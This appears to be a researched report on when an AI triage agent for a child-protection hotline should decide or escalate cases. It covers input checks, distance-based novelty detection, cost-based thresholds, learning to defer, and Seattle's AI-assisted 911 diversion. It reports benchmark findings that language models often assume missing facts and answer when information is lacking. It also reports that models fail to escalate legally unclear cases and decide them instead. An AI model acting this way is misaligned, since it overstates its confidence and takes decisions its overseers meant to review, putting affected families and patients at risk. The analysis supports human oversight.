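The simplest checks are fixed rules that run before the agent ranks anything. A program can look for empty fields and impossible values, such as a child aged 140. It can also compare the day's batch with a normal day's. If about 40 of the hotline's 100 families usually have no earlier reports and today 95 have none, the database has almost certainly failed. This check could catch a fault like the false zeros in Allegheny County's live data.

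Developers sometimes create such zeros deliberately. *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025* (Cai and Tsai, 2026) describes a model that predicts which inspections of restaurants and other food businesses will find serious hazards. A business with no earlier inspections gets zeros for past violations, just like one that was inspected and had no violations. The model can distinguish the two because it also receives the number of earlier inspections, but an agent without that field could not. The model replaces any category absent from its training data, such as a new city, with a single "unknown" code. An operator can count how often that code appears and send those cases to a person.

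The operator can also keep a list of case types the agent must not rank, such as reports in untested languages or claims under a rule that has just changed. A list is the most dependable protection against known gaps, and it may be the only one that works on the first day of a change in law. But it can't include an event nobody has thought of, and a single false value that looks plausible will still pass input checks.

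### Measuring distance from known cases

A distance check looks for reports unlike any in the past data. A language model first turns each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The operator computes embeddings for a large set of past reports and then measures how far each new one lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

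d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new report's embedding, μ is the average of the past ones, and Σ describes how much the past ones vary in each direction. A step in a direction in which reports rarely vary counts for more.

The operator then needs a cutoff. *AT-CXR* (2025), which describes an AI agent for triaging chest X-rays, sets its cutoff at the 95th percentile of the distances in a reference set. If an X-ray lies beyond the cutoff, the agent must run a further check or abstain. A 95th-percentile cutoff flags about one familiar case in 20, so on the hotline it would flag around five ordinary reports a day.

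A distance check works well when the unfamiliar text is very different. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, based on a text's nearest neighbours, to detect harmful messages after learning only from harmless ones. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of harmful messages, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless ones in two tests, while the best competing methods flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. It also worked about equally well in more than 14 languages after training only on English. This helps avoid false alarms, but it suggests that a distance check may not react to a change of language at all. If nobody has tested the agent in Somali, for example, checking the case's language against a list of tested languages is a safer way to recognise that a Somali case is unfamiliar.

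Distance is much less effective at identifying unfamiliar cases when they resemble familiar ones, as a report about drugged sweets resembles other school reports. Li and colleagues trained an image model on cats, trucks and aeroplanes, then used distance to pick out dogs. Dog images were further away than familiar images only 53.7% of the time, because the training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats. Hospital records can pose the same difficulty. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) compared detection methods on intensive-care data, treating patients from certain care units or ethnic groups as unfamiliar. In several comparisons, a cutoff that flagged 95% of one group also flagged about 95% of the other, which is no better than chance.

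Researchers disagree on whether to measure distance with a model that has had extra training on the task. Ganguly and colleagues cite evidence that such training breaks up the natural clusters of texts, so that unfamiliar texts fall in the gaps and are harder to detect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which extra training on familiar data improved detection. An operator could test models with and without the extra training on past reports of a type left out of the reference set.

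### Comparing several models

If several models rank the same report differently, at least one of them must be wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that comparing models catches some errors that repeated runs of one model miss. One model may give the same wrong answer every time, while another is just as confident in a different wrong answer. A version that needs less computation has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how improbable that wording is under the second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that this measure predicted errors on general-knowledge and mathematics questions better than the first model's own confidence.

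The method fails when the models share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so disagreement may become less informative as models improve.

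Disagreement between models may still be a useful warning when the majority is wrong. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so on about nine out of ten questions that the majority got wrong, some model had the correct answer. But escalating every report on which even one model dissents would probably escalate many that the majority had ranked correctly.

### Asking the language model itself

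A language model can also say that it lacks a fact or that the rules don't settle a case. Han, Young and colleagues (2026), in *PSEBench*, tested this with 5,074 synthetic reports of hospital incidents. The models had to decide whether Minnesota law required the hospital to report each one to the state. They could ask questions first, and they could answer "uncertain" if the law was unclear, which meant escalating the case. These are the results for five of the 15 models:

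| Model | Asked nothing when a key fact was missing | Escalated when the law was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 7.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B (a medical model) | 98.8% | 2.3% |

GPT-5 was right on 97.0% of the complete cases, almost the same as GPT-5.5, so accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to whether a model will escalate unclear ones. When the models failed to escalate, they mostly decided the incident was reportable, which is over-triage. The strongest models tested decided roughly a third of the cases they should have escalated, though the 257 unclear cases came from only 11 templates and newer models may do better.

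Models often assume facts that are missing from a case. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), which asked models to apply clinical scoring systems with some items missing, 102 of 125 errors arose this way. The risk is especially high with benefit claims, because claimants often don't know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes the same point about people without lawyers, and cites a 2025 test in which models silently assumed missing facts 41.1% of the time.

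A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. It is therefore safer to have the agent list the missing facts as a separate step and use a fixed rule to determine what happens next.

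Operators should also be careful about using AI to grade this behaviour. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether four models showed suitable doubt. Two independent clinicians found suitable doubt in 52% and 70% of 50 responses, while AI judges found it in 66% to 84%. Some of the gap between the stricter clinician and the AI judges therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as suitable doubt.

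### Matching the response to the cause

When a key fact is missing, the agent should ask for it. If the caller has gone, the operator can have the agent rank the report several times with different plausible values for that fact. For example, if a child's age is missing but the report lands in the top 20 whether the child is one or 15, it gets a visit today. If the age changes the result, a person should decide. Tests that remove facts should check under-triage as well as overall accuracy. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) found that GPT-4o's ratings of child patients agreed slightly more often with the nurses' when the physical examination was missing, but under-triage rose.

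The agent should escalate a case that involves a new kind of person or event and state the specific reason, such as "report in Somali, agent not tested in Somali", because "low confidence" would leave the reviewer guessing. If such cases keep arriving, including similar past cases in the prompt may help the agent with them. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on 580 emergency patients from a Korean hospital. Accuracy rose from 52.0% with no examples to 71.8% when each prompt included 40 similar past cases from a different hospital that used the same triage scale. Many triage rules are unwritten, so past decisions may be the only way to teach them.

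If a data feed breaks or a law changes, the agent should stop ranking cases in the affected category, because the fault affects all of them. Escalating the reports one by one would overwhelm the reviewers and hide the common cause. If today's earlier reports have all loaded as zeros, no ranking that uses them is safe, and staff should return to their previous procedure until someone repairs the feed. If a law changes, the person who maintains the rules should switch off the affected category on the day the law takes effect and keep it off until the agent passes a new test.

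### Whether unusual people wait longer

Any rule that escalates unfamiliar cases will tend to escalate cases from small groups more often. Suppose 80 of the hotline's 100 reports are in English, and the agent decides 72 of those but only eight of the 20 in other languages. Coverage, the share of reports the agent decides, is 80% overall, but 90% for English reports and 40% for the rest. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measures this disparity as overall coverage minus the lowest group's coverage, which here is 40 points.

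Setting the same error limit for every group doesn't remove the difference. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a group with more errors must then get fewer automatic decisions. Escalation can also widen gaps in accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which leaving out uncertain cases lowered accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results. This can happen if the model is more confident in its errors about a group than in its correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for putting off people it would rather not serve.

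The best evidence from emergency triage is more reassuring. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used records from two US hospitals to simulate a system that hides doubtful predictions and leaves those patients to the clinician's judgment, and compared error rates by race, age and gender. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than clinicians working alone and didn't widen the differences between groups. When the clinicians were more accurate, working alone was about as fair or fairer. One of the models was artificial, built to be right 95% of the time, and the study also simulated the clinicians' responses, so it can't show how real staff would behave.

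Ranking everyone automatically isn't neutral either. Lee and colleagues found that some language models changed a patient's urgency level when only the stated sex or race changed. Escalation helps the unusual group if a competent person reads its reports promptly, but harms it if the reports wait longer or go to less accurate reviewers. An operator should therefore record each group's waiting time after escalation as well as its coverage. If the Somali reports wait until the next day because nobody on shift can read them, the hotline needs an interpreter. Lowering the agent's standards for those reports would only hide the delay.

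## Deciding when to hand a case to a person

An agent can decide some cases without a person even when it is unsure. If it is 80% sure of a decision that staff can easily reverse, it may as well go ahead, but 95% could be too low for closing a report about a baby. The usual way to set the confidence threshold is to compare the resources a review would take with the harm a mistake would do.

### The threshold rule

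Suppose a review costs r, a wrong action costs w and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Escalating costs r, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Acting alone is therefore at least as good when

(1 − p)w ≤ r, or p ≥ 1 − r/w

The agent should escalate a case when its confidence is below 1 − r/w, where r is the loss from a review and w is the loss from a mistake. If a mistake is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold is 90%. The agent should then act at 95% confidence, where the expected loss from a mistake is half the loss from a review, and escalate at 80%, where it is twice the loss from a review.

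*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) applied the rule to language models and proved that no other threshold has as low an expected loss if the agent's confidence is calibrated.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But a high threshold is hard to check. An agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 12% chance of making no more than two mistakes in 100 judgments, which would make it appear to be right at least 98% of the time.

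Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overstates its confidence by five points, a threshold of 90% works like one of 85%, where the expected cost of a mistake is one and a half times the cost of a review. If the agent's confidence numbers are wrong but its more confident judgments are still more accurate, the operator can try many thresholds on past cases and keep the cheapest. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes this approach for content moderation and calculates the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay.

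A confidence threshold works well only if the most confident judgments are the most accurate. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that a stricter threshold is guaranteed not to reduce accuracy only if judgments above any threshold are at least as accurate as those in any band just below it. False zeros like those in Allegheny County's data could break this condition by making the agent's judgments at 99% confidence wrong more often than those at 95%. A stricter threshold would then keep the less accurate ones. In Doku's tests, thresholds worked almost as they should when the uncertainty came from too little data. But when film ratings had changed over time, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as leaving out cases at random did.

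The rule also doesn't cover unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates these from ambiguous cases, where the model can't recover the right answer from the facts it has. The agent should therefore check first whether a report is unfamiliar and, if it is, escalate it however confident the agent is.

### Upgrades and downgrades

Each kind of mistake an agent can make needs its own threshold. Suppose the hotline's operator decides that a wrong downgrade, which moves an urgent report down the queue, is as bad as having to do 50 reviews, and that a wrong upgrade, which moves a less urgent one up, is as bad as having to do 4.

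| Action | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 90% confidence | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | 50 reviews | 98% | 5 reviews | Escalate |
| Upgrade | 4 reviews | 75% | 0.4 reviews | Act alone |

At 90% confidence the agent may therefore upgrade a report alone but not downgrade one, even though it is equally sure of both.

When a report must move either up or down, both thresholds can be stated as the chance that the report is urgent. The agent may move it down without review if that chance is at most 2%, and up without review if it is at least 75%. A reviewer decides everything in between. This range is wide, and when the review queue is crowded, each additional review delays others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) examines this problem.

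If no reviewer is available, the agent should move the report up whenever the chance that it is urgent exceeds 4/(4 + 50), or about 7%. It can therefore be right to treat a report as urgent when it probably isn't. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Some mistakes are also worse than others. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment. A hotline could similarly count a wrong downgrade as equivalent to 100 reviews if the report involves a baby, which would raise the confidence needed to downgrade without review to 99%.

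The penalty for a wrong upgrade should include the harm to any family it pushes out of the top 20. If the displaced report has a 10% chance of being urgent, displacing it adds an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5 reviews. This brings the total penalty to 9 reviews and raises the upgrade threshold from 75% to 89%.

Separate thresholds may help even if all mistakes are equally serious. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when a classifier's probabilities are inexact, a threshold for each class gives a better balance between errors and rejected cases than a single threshold does. An agent might, for example, be overconfident about downgrades but not about upgrades.

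### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a share q of escalated cases still ends in the wrong action. Escalating then costs r + qw instead of r, and the agent should act alone when

(1 − p)w ≤ r + qw, or p ≥ 1 − r/w − q

If q is 5%, the threshold falls from 98% to 93% for a downgrade and from 75% to 70% for an upgrade. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one.

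The operator has to measure q on escalated cases, which are probably harder than average, and count only mistakes as serious as the one the agent might make. When the agent proposes a downgrade, a reviewer can wrongly approve it, a loss equal to 50 reviews, or wrongly refuse it, a loss equal to 4. If the reviewer misjudges 5% of urgent reports and 5% of the others, most mistakes near the threshold will be refusals, because nearly all the reports there can wait. The right threshold for acting alone is then about 97.5%. Using the reviewer's overall error rate as q would lower it to 93%, and the agent would make far too many downgrades without review.

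Under the formula, an agent can also act alone more often when its reviewers are worse. If q were 20%, the agent could downgrade reports on its own at 78% confidence. This might be the best policy with those reviewers, but the service should probably improve its reviews first.

An agent that is still talking to a caller can also ask another question before it decides. Suppose it is 90% sure that a report can wait, and asking a question counts as a loss of 0.1 reviews. In 80% of cases the answer raises its confidence to 99.5%, and in the other 20% the answer lowers it to 52%. The agent's average confidence is still 90%, but it can now act alone on the 80%, with an expected loss of 0.25 reviews per report, and escalate the rest, with a loss of 1 review each. Including the question, the expected loss is 0.5 reviews per report, half that of escalating every report at once. On an emergency call,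 though, the delay could do more harm than this saves.

Shaikh proves that the best policy for such an agent still uses a threshold, which can change as the work goes on. The proof assumes that, given the correct answer, each new piece of evidence is independent of the rest, but this is often untrue of what a caller says. Shaikh's only test with real models used two that write code, so there is no direct evidence yet for agents that question callers.

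### Escalating where the person does better

A single value of q treats a reviewer as equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. The model learns how accurate both it and the reviewer are on different cases, then hands over the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better. In the formula, the fixed q becomes q(x), the reviewer's chance of a costly mistake on case x.

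Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should decide those cases even though it is uncertain. The table shows two invented reports to the hotline, with a wrong decision given the same weight as 50 reviews.

| Report | Agent's chance of a mistake | Reviewer's chance of a mistake | Expected cost if the agent decides | Expected cost if it escalates | Better choice |
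|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a bruise | 10% | 12% | 5 | 7 | Agent decides |
| Message in local slang | 6% | 1% | 3 | 1.5 | Escalate |

A plain threshold of 98% would escalate both reports. Lowering it to 92% would be worse, because the agent would then escalate only the bruise report, on which the reviewer is less accurate than the agent.

Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for declining to answer, is a special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer does equally well on every case. They tested their method with three kinds of simulated reviewer: one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one whose accuracy varied between groups. Learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined decisions, and often both. Real reviewers may be harder to learn from, because their weaknesses are less regular than those of simulated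 reviewers.

The method also affects which groups' cases the agent should escalate. If reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased agent should escalate fewer of that group's cases, even if it is less sure about them. An operator who looked only at the agent's confidence would escalate more of them.

When there are several reviewers, the agent must also choose among them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test with small photographs and three partly simulated experts, each knowledgeable about four of the ten kinds of object shown. The experts chosen by the learned method were right much more often than those chosen by a simple rule, which sent cases below 50% confidence to a random expert. But the simple rule is a weak comparison, since any sensible hotline would already send a report in Somali to someone who reads Somali. The skills available can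 also change as reviewers gain experience, get tired or leave, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

Learning to defer needs more data than setting a confidence threshold does. It requires many cases that reviewers have judged and whose right answers are known, including some that the agent would normally decide alone. If reviewers see only escalated reports, nobody can tell how well they would do on the others. A hotline with little data could start by comparing the agent's and the reviewers' error rates on a few broad types of report, then escalate the types where reviewers are more accurate by enough to justify their time.

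### Ranking by expected harm

An agent can choose the most likely band for each case and still put the cases in a dangerous order. Suppose report A has an 80% chance of involving no harm and a 20% chance of involving harm that the operator rates at 100, while report B is certain to involve harm rated at 10. A's most likely band is "can wait", so an agent that ranks by most likely band will put B first. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. It is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for A and 10 for B, so A should go first.

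*Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE* (Samadian, Chong et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses expected values to predict the urgency of emergency patients. The tool finds similar past patients and weights each outcome by how often it occurred among them. In one example, a 54-year-old has chest pain, shortness of breath and a fast pulse. Some similar past patients had a heart attack or a related condition, or a blood clot in the lung. Because missing either could do great harm, the tool rates the patient as highly urgent even though the pain might come from anxiety.

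In 2,501 visits to a Boston hospital, adding the expected value raised one model's accuracy from 60.5% to 70.5%. The expected value alone reached 69.0%, so the model added very little. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded triage level, so these results support using expected values to predict urgency but can't show that patients would come to less harm.

The agent should rank cases by the harm that waiting would add. Suppose a visit today would prevent all of B's harm but only 30% of A's possible harm. The visit would then prevent an expected harm of 10 for B and 0.2 × 100 × 0.3 = 6 for A, so B should go first after all. An agent that ranks by the severity of the worst outcome will send staff to cases where a visit today makes little difference.

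Ranking by expected harm also makes some escalations unnecessary, because a doubtful report that might be serious already moves up the queue. A quick review of A could still be worthwhile, since it has an 80% chance of freeing a visit for another family.

### Legally unclear reports

When no reviewer is available, an agent should lean towards the safer action, but language models often do this even when they can escalate. In Han and colleagues' test of hospital incident reports, ten of the 15 models each marked between 65% and 98% of the legally unclear reports "reportable" instead of escalating them. MedGemma, a medical model, marked 253 of the 257 unclear reports "reportable" and escalated none. Two patient-safety experts checked 30 of these reports and agreed that the law didn't settle any of them, so the reports do seem to have been unclear.

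Han and colleagues consider this behaviour unsafe because it would flood the reporting system with cases that the law doesn't settle. It could be reasonable if missing a reportable incident would do great harm and nobody could review the unclear cases. But these models could escalate, and they weren't told how much work a review would take or how much harm a mistake would do. We therefore can't tell whether they were overconfident or trying to be cautious.

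The test also shows why an operator should look at more than the share of unclear cases that a model escalates. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated almost equal shares, but among the unclear cases they didn't escalate, Gemini marked 28 "not reportable" and GPT-5.5 marked only two. If wrongly dropping a report is as bad as 50 reviews and wrongly filing one is as bad as 4, this difference matters far more than the small gap in escalations. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that it also escalated about 108 reports that had a definite answer. GPT-5.5 did this about once. The same comparison would be useful for newer models.

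### Putting a price on mistakes

Staff can use these calculations without putting a price on a child's injury. In Elkan's paper, costs don't have to be in money, and multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no decision. Staff therefore only need to agree on a ratio, for example by asking how many reviews they would carry out to prevent one wrong downgrade. This only partly answers the objection that nobody can say how many reviews a child's injury is worth.

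Every threshold implies a ratio, even if the operator never chose one. An operator who sets the threshold at 90% is treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a review, perhaps without realising it. Leaving the decision to a language model means accepting whatever ratio its behaviour implies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implied thresholds from about 53% to over 91%, which correspond to ratios from about 2 to more than 11.

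People who can't agree on one ratio may still agree on a range. The table shows how the threshold for a downgrade changes with how serious a mistake would be.

| Cost of a wrong downgrade | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 reviews | 95% |
| 50 reviews | 98% |
| 100 reviews | 99% |
| 200 reviews | 99.5% |

If people's estimates of how serious a wrong downgrade is differ by a factor of ten, they will disagree only about downgrades where the agent's confidence is between 95% and 99.5%. At 90%, they would all want the agent to escalate. The operator can count how many reports a day fall in the disputed range and, if there are only a few, escalate them all. The disputed range is wider when mistakes are less serious. If some people consider a wrong upgrade as bad as 2 reviews and others as bad as 20, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

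Whoever writes down the costs should measure them all from the same starting point. Elkan describes a published cost table for bank loans that breaks this rule. It charges the bank nothing for refusing an applicant who would have defaulted, but one unit for refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. A hotline would make a similar mistake if it counted a child's injury as a cost of missing a visit and then counted preventing the same injury as a benefit of making the visit.

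An operator can also limit the error rate instead of deciding how many reviews an error is worth. Doku cites a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that lets a model decline enough cases to keep its error rate on the rest below a chosen target. A rule that no more than 1% of the agent's downgrades may be wrong is probably easier to explain to the public than a rule that one wrong downgrade is as bad as 50 reviews. But someone still has to justify the 1%, and because the limit applies to the average, the error rate on the least certain cases can be much higher.

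Some people will say that no number of saved reviews could justify a particular mistake. The formula can represent this view too, because as w grows, the threshold approaches 100% and the agent never acts alone. A fixed rule, such as "always escalate before closing a report about a child under one", is simpler and safer. Pennsylvania's requirement to investigate every report of legally defined abuse is already such a rule. A fixed rule also doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it still works when the agent is confidently wrong. But every rule takes reviewers' time. If 15 of the hotline's 100 reports meet one of the rules, staff must do 15 reviews a day before the agent escalates anything because of doubt.

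## What the agent may do with a case it is unsure about

If staff reviewed every doubtful case, they would have little time for anything else. But an agent can do other things with a case besides deciding or escalating it. The options differ mainly in whether anyone notices when the agent is wrong and whether there is still time to correct the mistake.

### Six actions

The table lists six actions, starting with those whose mistakes are easiest to notice and undo. The examples come from the invented hotline.

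| Action | Example | Who would notice a mistake | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one more question | The agent asks a teacher how old the child is | The teacher, at once | Yes, at the price of a minute |
| Recommend without acting | The agent suggests "can wait" to a supervisor | The supervisor, if they check | Yes, nothing has happened yet |
| Upgrade provisionally | The agent puts a report in today's top 20 until a supervisor reads it | The supervisor, or the investigator at the visit | Yes, until the visit |
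| Keep the existing order | The agent leaves a report where it stood | Whoever reaches it, perhaps days later | Yes, but the family has already waited |
| Divert | The agent sends a report to a family-support charity | The charity, if it looks and reports back | Only if the charity returns the case |
| Close | The agent marks a report "no action" | Usually nobody, until another report arrives | Only if someone reopens it |

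Saying that an agent "only recommends" gives very little information about the risk, because a recommendation is harmless only until a person accepts it. After that, it is as hard to undo as the action it recommended. If a supervisor wrongly accepts "can wait", the report stays in the queue, where a colleague may find it the next day, but wrongly accepting "close" removes the report from the queue.

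A provisional upgrade needs a deadline and a limit. Suppose the hotline lets the agent fill up to three of the day's 20 visits with doubtful reports, and a supervisor must confirm each one by 11 a.m. If the supervisor rejects two, the two families displaced by those reports get their visits back. Without the deadline, investigators would set off before the supervisor had decided, and the upgrade would no longer be provisional. The limit keeps an overcautious agent from filling the whole list with reports it knows little about.

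An agent that keeps the existing order is still choosing to rely on that order. On many hotlines that would be the order of arrival, so an urgent report that came in 60th would stay 60th. Keeping the order is sensible when cases are nearly tied, but not when a report might be very urgent.

The chance of catching a mistake also belongs in the threshold calculation. If staff catch a share c of the agent's mistakes in time to prevent the harm, the expected loss from a mistake falls from w to (1 − c)w, and the agent may act alone when

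p ≥ 1 − r/((1 − c)w)

In the earlier example, wrongly treating an urgent report as one that can wait causes a loss of 50 reviews. If staff work through the lower part of the queue each afternoon and catch 60% of such mistakes in time, the expected loss is 20 reviews and the threshold is 95%. If the agent closes the report and nobody looks at it again, the loss is still 50 and the threshold is 98%. An agent that is 96% sure a report can wait may therefore move it down the queue but not close it. Until someone has measured c for closed or diverted cases, it is safest to assume that c is zero.

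### Why diverting and closing hide errors

Staff learn about an agent's mistakes mostly from the cases they handle. Suppose the hotline's agent closes 30 of the day's 100 reports, two of which are urgent. Investigators visit 20 families and find that six of the visits could have waited. The day's record then contains the six cases of over-triage but not the two mistaken closures. A manager reading it would conclude that the agent is too cautious and might let it close 40 reports.

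Retraining can make this worse. If developers treat a closed report with no later record of harm as a correct decision, the next version of the agent will learn to close more reports like it. Some of the children in those reports will have been harmed, but nobody recorded it because nobody visited.

Some hidden mistakes come to light later, for example when a neighbour reports the family again or a child turns up in hospital. But this takes time, and the mistakes found this way are mostly the worst ones. Journalists in Kentucky could count dismissed reports that were followed by a death or near-death, but not those followed by months of neglect. Only a random check of closed and diverted cases would give a fair count of the mistakes.

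Diverting a case is less dangerous than closing it if the other service gives the case a second check. To do this, the other service must be able to send the case back and must tell the first service what happened. The case should also return automatically if nobody has dealt with it by a set time. Without these arrangements, diverting a case is close to closing it, except that the person concerned believes help is coming.

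### Seattle's nurse line

The best-documented example of AI-assisted diversion is in Seattle. In 2022 the city's fire department, which handles medical 911 calls, began transferring some callers with apparently minor problems to nurses at a call centre in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the caller to a clinic by car or order an ambulance. American Medical Response, the private company that provides most of Seattle's ambulance transport, runs the line. The department added AI in December 2023. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that software from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical call and alerts the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer it.

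The software therefore only recommends transferring a caller to a nurse, but the city can barely see when a transfer was a mistake. AMR's ambulances normally have to arrive within 11½ minutes for more urgent calls and an hour for less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time, or the company pays penalties. When the nurse line opened, the city exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from these standards and stopped tracking how long they take. Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny* that dispatchers transferred about 8,000 callers in the most recent full year, and nurses ordered more than 4,600 exempt ambulance rides. Nurses can send a caller back to the dispatchers, which the city and AMR describe as an important safeguard, but AMR says they rarely do. That could mean that nearly all the transfers are sound or that the nurses miss some unsound ones,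 and nobody can tell which without data on outcomes.

The city made these changes almost two years before the prompts began, and the death that drew attention to the changes also came before the prompts. On 8 April 2022, Pamela Hogan, aged 71, called 911 because knee pain had kept her in bed all day. A dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times. On one of those calls, she said she had congestive heart failure and asked whether that would move her up, but the dispatcher did not reassess her. When an ambulance came, more than ten hours after her first call, she did not answer her phone and the crew left. Someone found her body about six weeks later.

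It is unclear whether the wait killed her. The medical examiner listed heart disease as the probable cause of death, and phone records suggest she was still alive two days after the first call. The city and AMR denied her estate's claims. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026, and EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) notes that the agreement is confidential.

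AI had no part in Hogan's case, but her death shows what can happen to a caller on the route that the software now recommends. Some three dozen patients who called after her and were not sent to the nurse line got AMR ambulances before hers came. She had left the main queue, so the new information about her heart had no effect on her place in it. A caller who has spoken to a nurse cannot update the nurse line directly and can only dial 911 again. Any service that diverts cases needs a rule for such updates, and the simplest is to rank the case again each time the person calls.

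There is little public evidence on the prompts themselves. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% rise in transfers. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. The rise reflects a change in dispatchers' behaviour that the software may not have caused, and either a good tool or a bad one could produce it. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened.

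The callers' outcomes would be better evidence. AMR's figures for 2024 show that nurses sent 59% of the Seattle callers they triaged to emergency departments by ambulance and another 14% by ride-share car. Transferring these callers to nurses was not necessarily wrong, since a patient may need a hospital without needing it quickly. But most of the callers ended up where a direct ambulance would have taken them, so the length of the wait matters a lot, and the city doesn't record it. In May 2026 the department had no measures to publish of whether the AI improved outcomes. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that officials said at a council committee meeting in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI.

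In older Danish studies, Corti's software recognised cardiac arrest in emergency calls faster than dispatchers did, but with more false alarms. Such a false alarm sends a crew to someone who is breathing, and the crew reports the mistake within minutes. In Seattle's live calls, the software instead recommends a slower response, and the mistakes that matter most are missed emergencies. Good results at spotting cardiac arrests are weak support for this use. Sayre said in 2025 that the work had validated the system and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. That step seems premature without outcomes from the less serious ones.

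The department and the company both reply that people remain in charge. Assistant chief Chris Lombard called the approach conservative and said dispatchers have the final authority and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. A Corti spokesperson said trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, the software supports them without overriding clinical judgment, and the rise in transfers was in line with those protocols. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the council that the department has too few crews for a fast-growing number of calls. His argument is serious because an ambulance taking someone with a sore throat to hospital isn't available for a stroke. AMR says it no longer pays late penalties on the calls that still have time standards, and partly credits the nurse line.

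These replies answer the charge that a machine decides who gets an ambulance, but not the question of what happens to people after a wrong transfer. Dispatchers get no more information about that than the software does, and a dispatcher who never hears that a transfer went wrong has no reason to distrust the next prompt. Scoggins said of the diverted calls that "they are now out of our system", and KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight.

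Because the records are missing, no one can check whether the 2019 memo was right to warn of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, either. The city technology officer who wrote it also recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that her recommendations apparently led to almost nothing. If the software misheard callers with a certain accent and sent more of them to the nurse line, those callers would wait longer on average, but the city has no waiting times to compare. According to EMS1's report on the memo, experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until someone completes a public evaluation.

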